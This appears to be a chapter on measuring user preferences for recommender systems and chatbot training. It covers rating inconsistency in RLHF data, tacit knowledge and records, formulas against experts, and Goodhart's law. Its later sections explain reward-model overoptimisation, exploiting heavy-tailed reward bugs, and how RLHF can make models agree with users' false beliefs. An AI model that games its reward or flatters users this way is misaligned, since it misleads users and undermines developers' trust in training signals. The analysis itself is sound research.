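
In practice, researchers often apply neither account with much care. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify the expected relations, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Alexandrova and Haybron argue in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* that balancing many sources of evidence is defensible in principle, but that well-being researchers concentrate on statistical tests and avoid theory. Suppose people who have learned to expect little from life report being satisfied with it. Even if their answers were reliable and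 correlated with everything they should, we would still have to decide whether this satisfaction counts as well-being.

Jacobs and Wallach brought these checks to computing. They argue that software that scores, say, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending measures constructs nobody can observe, so its designers should test it as psychologists test a questionnaire. They also say designers should examine the consequences of using a measure. Borsboom would object, because he thinks people have already attached too many questions to the concept of validity for it to be useful.

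### Ratings with no preference behind them

Even with a clear definition of "helpful" and careful instructions, developers may collect ratings from people who have no view on what they are rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this happens often in the data that companies use to train chatbots. They divide ratings into four types. In each of these examples, one person gave different scores out of 100 to the same reply:

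| Type | Where the rating comes from | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but answers anyway | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the task or isn't paying attention | A reply that repeats the user's message word for word | 47, 1 |
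| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The first two types come from older research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later work on decisions found that people may choose A over B but rate B higher, and that they respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate".

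Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better. They also accept that someone who picks A over B 75% of the time may have a weak preference, which a Bradley–Terry score can represent. But they are concerned that the same 75% could come from A's position on the screen or from the phrasing, which would give the same score.

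Developers can check a measure by showing people the same item again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the two replies, or comparing answers to different questions about the same value. None of these checks would catch a failure of invariance, where different people interpret the same question differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will pass every check.

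### How often do people contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two public datasets. In PRISM, people talk to chatbots and score the replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart.

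In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were such cases. An appendix gives a rate of 55%, based on 43,933 pairs. The larger set probably includes different replies to the same message, which people can reasonably score differently, so 20% looks like the better estimate.

In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) were at least 15 points apart. The ratings came from only seven pairs of requests, four of which differ in substance. In one pair, for example, one request asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other asks for more graphic abuse. The detailed results imply that in 106 of the 240 cases, people gave the higher score to the request the researchers considered more harmful, so those people were not contradicting themselves.

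The three remaining pairs are better evidence, because the researchers judged the requests in each to be equivalent. About 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. Differences this large occurred in 24% of paired ratings for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, but only 5% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Wording seems to matter more when a request is technical, perhaps because people can't tell what the request would lead to.

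Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given scores at least 15 points apart to exactly the same message and reply. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These are proportions of the contradictions, so we can't infer from them how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

The classification also depends on whether the researchers could imagine a preference about the content. They couldn't for greetings, which helps explain why they classified all 18 contradictions on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. PRISM shows people several replies side by side at the start of a conversation, so someone might score a plain greeting 100 next to three odd replies and 50 next to three warmer ones. The scores would then be poor absolute ratings, but the person could still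 have a stable preference between the replies.

### Who gets filtered out?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and called it harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 (7%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, so the figure for removing inconsistent raters should be 11%. Most PluriHarms requests are also borderline cases, where verdicts change easily.

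An 11% change would still matter, but "inconsistent" means something unusual here. PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme / expected variance in random groups of that person's scores.

They treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But suppose two people rate requests about self-harm and privacy, half from people trying to prevent harm and half from people trying to cause it. Rosa gives 90 to every request about self-harm and 40 to every request about privacy. Karl gives 10 to every request from someone trying to prevent harm and 90 to the rest, whatever the theme. Rosa's ratio is 0 and Karl's is about 1, so a filter based on this ratio would keep Rosa's ratings and drop Karl's, although Karl read the requests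 more carefully.

This could easily happen in PluriHarms. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose a varied set from the results. Requests on the same theme should therefore get different scores.

The filter could also remove people who are torn. Someone who thinks a chatbot should stay neutral about celebrities, but also finds neutral answers evasive, may score the same reply 87 one day and 54 the next. A reward model trained only on consistent raters would miss that conflict. The more consistent half of the raters also scored requests 13 points higher on average, so filtering would teach the model a stricter standard of harm. Age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted the ratio, so a filter is less likely to exclude a particular social group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open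 whether filtering would produce better reward models.

Repeating some items would be a fairer test. Karl would give the same request the same score both times, while someone answering at random would not. A person who is torn would waver over the Kanye West item, but probably not over a reply that just repeats the question. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

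### Will you come back?

A platform can also test a survey by checking whether the answers predict what people do next. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, examines a question that asks viewers how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". It compares this question with two others, which ask viewers whether the video was worth their time and how well it matched their interests. Each question got about 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries.

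Answers to the new question correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with "matches your interests". Bakhshi and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions are related but distinct, since the correlations are well below 0.85. That alone is weak evidence, because noisy answers about a single state could correlate at 0.6 as well. The stronger evidence comes from predicting who would watch more than a minimal amount of video on the platform the next day:

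| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference, so it has good predictive validity as a measure of whether people intend to return. It also had an advantage over the other two questions, because it asked about what the researchers were trying to predict.

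Meta then trained a model to predict the answers and used it to adjust the ranking of videos. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. These drops are encouraging, since people presumably don't enjoy the videos they report. But the model used earlier negative feedback to make its predictions, so some of the improvement may come from that feedback rather than from the survey.

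Whether returning is the right criterion depends on what Meta wants to measure. Smokers' estimates of how likely they are to buy another packet will predict their purchases very well, but they don't show that smoking is good for them. Someone who learns how to fix a tap from one video may get a lot of value from it and have no reason to come back. Many of the students who would have paid to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok presumably returned to it the next day.

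Returning to an app is probably still a better sign of value than a long session, because in the two-selves model the reflective self decides whether to open it. But a habit or a notification could bring someone back without any such decision. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that next-day visits and a two-week experiment can't establish longer-run value to users. A more direct test would be to ask the same people a month later whether they were glad they had come back, although those answers would need validating too.

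## Tacit knowledge and what records leave out

People often know that they like something without knowing why. Maya may be sure she prefers lemon cake to strawberry but unable to say what the strawberry cake lacks. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called knowledge like this *tacit*, meaning that a person uses it but can't fully put it into words or rules.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, points out that people can cycle for years with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. We also read moods in faces without quite knowing how. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they need practice at the bedside to recognise it in a patient.

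Polanyi argues that we can rely on many small details while our attention is on something else. A batsman relies on the feel of the bat while he watches the ball, and he will miss if he looks at the bat instead. In one experiment he cites, psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of them. People came to expect a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not correctly identify them when asked.

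Both the person whose preferences we infer from behaviour and a practitioner who sees that behaviour in its setting may have tacit knowledge. The woman on the train may find the dog clip funny without being able to explain why. A host can often tell whether a guest who has finished a bowl of crisps wants more. A nurse may notice that a patient who says he is fine is in pain. Neither the host nor the nurse could write down a rule that would let a stranger do the same.

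### Unspoken or unsayable

Some knowledge stays tacit only because nobody has mentioned it. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None managed it from published descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser. One difficulty was that the length of certain wires mattered. The original builders had not realised this, but anyone could write it down once someone had noticed it.

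In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins calls this kind of knowledge *relational*, because it depends on who has talked to whom, what they keep secret and what they assume others know. Cycling involves *somatic* tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words because of how our bodies and brains work. Physicists can write equations for balancing a bicycle, but a learner can't solve them fast enough to stay upright. Cycling through a city also takes *collective* tacit knowledge, such as knowing when a driver's glance means "go ahead". These customs vary between places and change over time, and people learn them by living among others who follow them.

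These differences affect what a better questionnaire could achieve. The woman on the train knows she was looking for her ticket and would say so if the app asked, but she may never be able to say what made the dog funny, however many questions it asks.

### Explaining a taste for jam

Asking people why they like something may change how much they say they like it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams, which expert tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Both groups then rated the jams.

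The researchers compared how the students ranked the jams with how the experts ranked them. The correlation was 0.55 for students who had written about their subject, but only 0.11 for those who had written about the jams. A student who swapped the experts' top two jams, and also the next two, would score 0.8, while students who ranked the jams at random would average zero.

One explanation is that the reasons easiest to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, often did not cause people's first reaction. The students may have constructed a new preference to fit the reasons they had written. In a second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, Wilson and Schooler asked some to analyse their reasons and others to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both exercises moved students' choices away from expert opinion.

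But a student who dislikes the jam that experts rate best isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better test, which was whether people were happy with their choice later. They let students pick a poster to take home. Students who had first thought about their reasons tended to choose a different type of poster than the other students did, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it.

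The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* raises further doubts about the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have forgotten or confused some of the tastes. In an early version, students who wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but only five students did this.

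Later evidence on asking for reasons is mixed. In 2000, McMackin and Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements, but not at a task better suited to analysis. A well-known study supported a stronger claim, that people make better complex choices when they don't consciously think about them. In that study, 60% of people chose the best of four cars after being distracted with anagrams, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated. Many researchers failed to reproduce this result, and in a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they had deliberated or not. These experiments didn't test whether writing down reasons changes a rating, but they are a reason for caution about small studies such as the jam study, which had only about 25 students in each group.

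If the jam result is right, a survey should ask people how much they liked something before asking why. Asking viewers first whether a video was funny, informative or well made could change the overall rating they then give. The survey's designers might not notice, because the ratings could still match the reasons, as they closely did in the jam study. Someone checking for convergent validity could take that match as evidence that the ratings are valid, although writing the reasons may have changed the ratings.

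### Standard actions and portable records

The practitioner's knowledge can disappear even if nobody asks for reasons. Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, describes how designers traditionally fit computers into workplaces. They break an activity down into standard actions, such as borrowing a library book, returning it or declaring it missing. They work out which sequences of actions the institution permits, a set of rules Agre calls a *grammar of action*. They then get people to follow the rules, install equipment to record each action, and use the records for other purposes, such as evaluating performance.

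Agre had introduced this idea in *Surveillance and capture*, which contrasts it with Big Brother secretly watching. In capture, an organisation changes what people do so that a computer can track it. A library's records can show that a student borrowed a book and returned it two weeks later, but not that a librarian saw from the student's face that it was the wrong book and suggested another.

Designers who don't want to reorganise an activity can instead guess what people mean. Agre discusses a public display that used a camera to detect when passers-by glanced at it, and treated a glance as interest in the topic on the screen. This does little harm when not much depends on the guess. But people who realised the display responded to their heads wanted clearer ways to control it. Once someone glances at the screen to change it, the glance is no longer the same evidence of interest.

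Organisations put up with these losses partly because people elsewhere can use standard records. The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), calls quantification a "technology of distance" because people who don't know or trust one another can still agree on how to do a calculation and check the result. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Limits of Data* (2024) that information becomes portable by losing context. A teacher's comment that an essay was muddled but had one brilliant idea is useful to someone who knows the student or has read the essay. A university can average the essay's grade with one from a chemistry lab, but it can't do that with written comments.

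People sometimes change the world to fit the record. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how German foresters from the late eighteenth century onwards measured forests by the timber they would yield. Their tables left out the plants and fallen branches that villagers used for food, fodder and firewood. Foresters then replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which were easier to count and cut. For a while the new forests matched the tables better than the old ones had, because the foresters had cleared away much of what the tables left out. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second often did much worse because the soil had deteriorated.

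### Counting what nurses do

Hospitals used to keep little record of what nurses did. Bowker, Star and Spasser write in *Classifying Nursing Work* that nurses' notes were the first records hospitals destroyed after a patient left, and that accountants often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room. Nurses contributed to the lack of records themselves. Many thought paperwork took time away from patients, and few wrote the required care plans.

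A team based in Iowa set out to change this with the Nursing Interventions Classification, a standard list of the things nurses do. The original version had 336 interventions, each with a name, a definition and a set of activities. Some are easy to identify, such as giving pain relief through an epidural. Others are harder to identify, such as "Humor", which means helping a patient notice and enjoy what is funny. Its fifteen activities include finding out what kind of humour the patient likes and encouraging silliness.

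Nurses had a lot to gain from such a list. Researchers could compare the same intervention in different hospitals and study whether it helped. Hospitals could work out what nursing cost and what it contributed. Members of the team complained, for example, that when nurses stood in for physical therapists at weekends, the nursing department didn't always get the money. A recognised body of knowledge would also help nurses defend their profession when managers reorganised hospitals. De Cordova, Lucero and colleagues (2010), in *Using the Nursing Interventions Classification as a Potential Measure of Nurse Workload*, later explored using the list to measure nurses' workload, although they accepted that it might not represent the complexity of the work.

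Bowker et al. quote a colleague's remark that "numbers beats no numbers every time", even when the numbers are poor. Nurses without figures were at a disadvantage in arguments about budgets. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position in 2025, when favourable user metrics outweighed their unease about a new model.

The list of fifteen activities fits some parts of nursing badly. Suppose a nurse makes an anxious patient laugh while changing his dressing. She can record "humor" as well as wound care, but not that the joke worked because she waited until he had spoken to his daughter. The list may help a beginner, much as a study of a cyclist's movements might help someone learning to ride, but she can't use it to judge whether a particular patient wants a joke that morning.

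Nurses who tried the system and the new software it came in said they had gone from experts to novices. They compared it to having to speak the language of a different foreign country every day. The Iowa team suspected that nurses sometimes picked whatever was already on the screen instead of searching for the right intervention. If so, the records partly reflected the layout of the menu. Two of the designers had also observed that nurses complain about forms but organise their care to get them filled in. A new form could therefore change the care as well as the record of it.

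Concern for the profession's reputation also influenced the list. The team left leech therapy out of the first edition, although published research supported including it, because they feared that critics would seize on its medieval associations. Anyone who studied nursing only through records based on that edition would have found no mention of the therapy. The team added it to the second edition, once the list had become better established.

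The team also left some things vague on purpose, standardising the names and definitions of interventions but giving hospitals some freedom over the activities. If the records described every small task, managers could more easily give the simpler ones to cheaper staff, even though a nurse can learn how a patient is doing by straightening his bed. The vagueness protected nurses' discretion but made the records less precise.

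Bowker and colleagues point out that it is hard to check the claim that such a system leaves out nothing vital. Someone who wants to show that something vital is missing needs evidence, but the records contain only what already has a category.

### The argument against relying on records

We can turn the worry about nursing records into a general argument:

1. People who see an act in its setting know things about it that they can't put into words.
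2. A record contains only what its designers put into words in advance, as categories and rules.
3. Records therefore leave this knowledge out.
4. Anyone who decides from the records alone has to decide without it.
5. They will therefore make worse decisions than someone who was there.

The first premise is at least partly true, but we shouldn't accept every claim to tacit knowledge. *Autonomy, evidence and intuition* (2010), which is about how nurses describe their decisions, notes that professionals have a reason to emphasise the parts of their work that seem to need special judgement. Good evidence would show that they can do something they can't explain, as the people who anticipated the shocks did. Some of what they know may merely be unspoken, in which case a better form could capture it.

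Even if the first four steps are right, the conclusion does not follow, because people on the spot may use their extra information badly.

### Formulas against experts

Part of what the historian Muller calls "metric fixation" is the belief that organisations can and should replace professional judgement with standardised numbers. For prediction, this belief has more evidence behind it than the name suggests. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as recovery or reoffending. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them.

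In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 136 studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in only 6% to 16%. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews. This is some evidence against the value of tacit knowledge, since an interview is where we would expect a skilled clinician to notice things that a form would miss.

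One reason for these results is that people are inconsistent. Suppose a doctor's usual way of weighing symptoms would correlate at 0.6 with patients' recovery if she applied it the same way every time. If tiredness and distraction reduce the reliability of her judgments to 0.7, the correlation falls to

0.6 × √0.7 ≈ 0.50.

A formula that used the doctor's usual weights would keep the full 0.6, so it could predict better than she does. Lewis Goldberg found this pattern in 1970 with 29 clinicians who used personality tests to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients. Formulas fitted to each clinician's judgments were more accurate than most of the clinicians. The clinicians didn't have to explain how they weighed the evidence, because Goldberg inferred it from their judgments.

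Formulas can depend on expert perception. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, three pathologists examined biopsies from people with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was usually fatal at the time. They rated nine features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were almost useless for predicting how long patients would live, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings did better. The pathologists were poor at combining what they saw, but the formula depended on their ability to read the slides.

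### A backflip that nobody described

The second premise is also too strong, because a record can contain choices people make or examples they give without explaining them. Polanyi himself describes how the British police built a picture of a suspect from a file of 550 facial features, such as sets of eyes, lips and chins. A witness who couldn't describe a face could still pick out the features that looked most like it.

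Paul Christiano and colleagues used a similar approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in joint angles and speeds. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The researchers then trained the robot with a reward model based on these choices.

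The robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less graceful backflip. Through the comparisons, the person had conveyed something about what a good backflip looks like that the researchers had failed to put into a formula.

This largely answers the argument as it applies to the person we are measuring. Maya doesn't need to explain what is wrong with strawberry cake, because we can learn which cake she prefers by letting her choose. If the jam study is right, her choice may even be a better guide when we don't ask her to explain it.

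Comparisons help the practitioner less, because they pass on only what the person making them can judge from the material in front of her. Polanyi describes how the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, Harry Gold, and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking. Similarly, an experienced nurse who compares two written accounts of a bedside conversation can't see the patient's expression. The knowledge can also stay tacit after someone has passed it on. A reward model may score backflips accurately without giving anyone a rule to read and check.

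### Losses that remain

Better formulas and comparisons can't account for facts that were never recorded. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a particular evening. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Meehl warned that clinicians see such exceptions too often, which helps explain why they predict less accurately than formulas. But his example also shows that an observer on the spot can notice facts the record leaves out, just as a passenger sitting opposite the woman on the train could see her looking for her ticket.

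The evidence for formulas also comes from cases where researchers could check the predictions against an outcome, such as a relapse, an arrest or a later diagnosis. A formula would probably beat a friend's guess about whether the woman will finish the bridge film. But we can't test which better predicts whether she will enjoy it until we agree on how to measure enjoyment. So the 136 studies give us little reason to trust a platform's model about her enjoyment over a friend watching her face.

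A record can also cause the knowledge it leaves out to disappear, if people stop using that knowledge. A hospital that judges nurses only by the interventions they enter may end up with nurses who are good at entering interventions. New nurses would then learn the job from them. The records might later match what nurses do quite well, as the timber tables matched the spruce plantations.

Finding such gaps requires looking beyond the records. Allen's *Making visible the unseen elements of nursing* reports on a large study of the "organising work" that nurses do every day. This work has always been part of nursing, but people have recently come to see it as a distraction from patient care, and Allen argues that this view undervalues it. Researchers at a platform could do a similar study on a small scale by sitting with a few dozen willing viewers and noting what was happening each time a video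 played to the end. This would not reveal everything the viewers felt, but it would show how often a video recorded as "fully consumed" had played while the viewer was doing something else.

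## Why optimising a proxy pulls it away from its target

Suppose 5% of completed views come from people who aren't looking at the screen. A platform that counts completed views just to measure enjoyment will overstate it a little. If the platform starts choosing videos to get more completed views, it may favour ones that people leave running while they cook, and the share of unwatched views will rise above 5%.

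The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in British monetary policy. In 1975 he warned that a regularity economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it to control the outcome. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who may have made the point first, argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern version to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

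A regularity can collapse even without the corruption that worried Campbell. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: selecting on noise, pushing a measure to extreme values, changing an indicator without changing the goal, and gaming by other people. These often occur together but need different remedies.

### Selecting on noise

Suppose each video has a true value to a viewer, and the platform sees only a score, which is the value plus a random error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A video that scores 4 might have a value of 4 and no error, but a value of 2 and an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely. Its expected value is 2. In general, when both means are 0,

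expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error).

If the error had a variance of 3, a video scoring 4 would have an expected value of only 1.

Selecting on a noisy score yields less value than the score, but it does no harm, because a higher score still means a higher expected value. If the platform picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 videos, that video's score will average about 4.6 and its value about 2.3. A random pick would have an average value of 0, and the platform would get about 3.2 if it could observe value directly.

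*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests correcting for it with Bayes' rule. In our example, that means halving every score, which makes the forecasts more accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. A new video that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 2. An established video that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 is a better choice, because its expected value is 2.4.

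### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are rare under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, but much more common than under a bell curve, where they almost never happen. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that independent heavy-tailed errors can erase the whole gain from selection. In the last column below, the error still has mean 0 and variance 1 but follows a heavy-tailed curve (a rescaled Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

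| Score | Expected value with bell-curve error | Expected value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 100 almost certainly comes from a rare, large error, such as a network of bots replaying the clip. As the platform selects for higher scores, its picks get closer to the average video.

This happens only if the error has a heavier tail than the value. If value followed the same heavy-tailed curve as error, with a few videos vastly better than the rest, value would still make up half of a high score on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the discrepancy between a proxy and its target determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful.

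Chatbot developers often try to contain errors in a reward model by limiting how far training can move the chatbot from the original model. They measure this drift by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if both models give every answer with the same probability. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a limit may not help when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose a bug gives one bizarre answer a reward of a million, and the original model produces it once in a trillion replies. If training makes the chatbot produce it once in 100,000 replies, the average reward rises by 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. If rewards followed a bell curve with a variance of 1, the same increase would need a KL divergence of at least 50.

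Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high reward. Giving the highest-reward text as the reply 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main problem with these two models, although no search can cover every possible text.

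Light-tailed errors can also erase the gain if they depend on value. Suppose raters judge excellent and terrible answers perfectly but make large random errors on middling ones, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. If the errors vary more than quality does, the very highest scores will go mainly to middling answers that raters happened to overrate.

### Leaving the familiar range

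A relation that holds in ordinary cases can fail in extreme ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer ones were always better. The model may learn that length is always good, although a twenty-page answer to a simple question is worse than a paragraph.

They measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the public. Smaller reward models learned from its choices between pairs of answers. The researchers then generated many answers to each question, kept the one that a small model scored highest, and checked its score from the large model. As the number of answers grew, the large model's score first rose and then fell. The results fitted the formula

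gain = d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on things like the size of the small model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of about 150 answers gives a KL divergence of 4 and a gain of 1, the highest possible. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives a KL divergence of 9 and a gain of only 0.75.

Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because the expected value would still rise with the score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is answers unlike those the small models were trained on. According to *Embedded Agency*, failures of this kind can come with little or no warning, because the relation between proxy and target may appear to hold everywhere anyone has checked.

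### Changing the indicator but not the goal

Shoe size may predict how well children read, but buying a child bigger shoes won't improve her reading. Similarly, people may be more likely to finish videos they like, so a platform that picks existing videos by completion rate may find some that people like. But raising a film's completion rate by cutting it to ten seconds won't make anyone like it more.

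Ranking items by an indicator can change the indicator. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people saw unfamiliar songs ranked by earlier downloads. Songs with an early lead attracted more downloads, which kept them near the top. A song's popularity varied widely between identical settings, and its quality, measured in a separate control condition, predicted its popularity poorly. Downloads partly reflected a song's position on the list.

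### Gaming by other people

Colonial officials in Hanoi once paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts how rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Video creators paid for completed views might promise a surprise at the end and never deliver it.

Old data can't show how people will game a new target, because nobody had a reason to game it when the data were collected. A platform could find a strong link between completion and enjoyment, start paying for completion, and weaken the link within weeks. More of the old data would reduce noise but wouldn't prevent this.

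### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also do harm by leaving out something people care about. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bigger bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by test results, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. A fixed salary may then be the best contract, even if the tests are accurate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this literature with the design of rewards for AI systems.

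*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a related result about a system that optimises only some of the features its designer cares about, when all the features compete for shared resources such as users' attention. If the system settles into a final state, every omitted feature will be at its minimum, because the system could otherwise get a higher score by lowering an omitted feature and using the freed resources to raise one it optimises.

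Their example is a feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but optimise only the first two. The total value is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Here is one possible path, assuming that no feature can fall below zero:

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
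| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the total value peaks midway and ends lower than it started. It stops falling only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, pushing the features too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad overall, which is typical when each extra unit of a feature adds less value or uses more resources. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough.

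*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that it is usually impossible or too costly for designers to list everything that matters, as it is for people who write contracts. Including the wrong things can also do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can lead a system to neglect the end. Suppose a video app gets 50 points when a user fixes her tap, and 1 point for each minute she watches. A helpful five-minute video earns 55 points, but an hour of unhelpful videos earns 60.

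### Agreeing with false beliefs

Someone who tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon may prefer an answer that agrees. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse when training on human preferences makes such agreement more common. They define a model's *sycophancy* as the average probability that it endorses a false belief the user has stated or implied, so a wrong answer to a neutral question doesn't count.

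In an idealised account of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(strength × reward), where strength is how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(strength × reward) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. If the optimisation is weak, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two kinds of answer.

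Stronger optimisation can reverse the result. Suppose a model originally agrees with the claim about the Great Wall 30% of the time. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% get 0, and the other 10%, which are especially charming, get 5. The average reward is lower for agreement (0.5) than for correction (1).

| Strength of optimisation | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
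| 0 (original model) | 30% |
| 0.2 | 29% |
| 1 | 71% |

A developer who tried only weak optimisation would think that training made the model slightly more truthful. Under stronger optimisation, the model mostly gives charming answers. A model that almost always agreed with the user before training, or almost always corrected them, would change much less under the same rewards.

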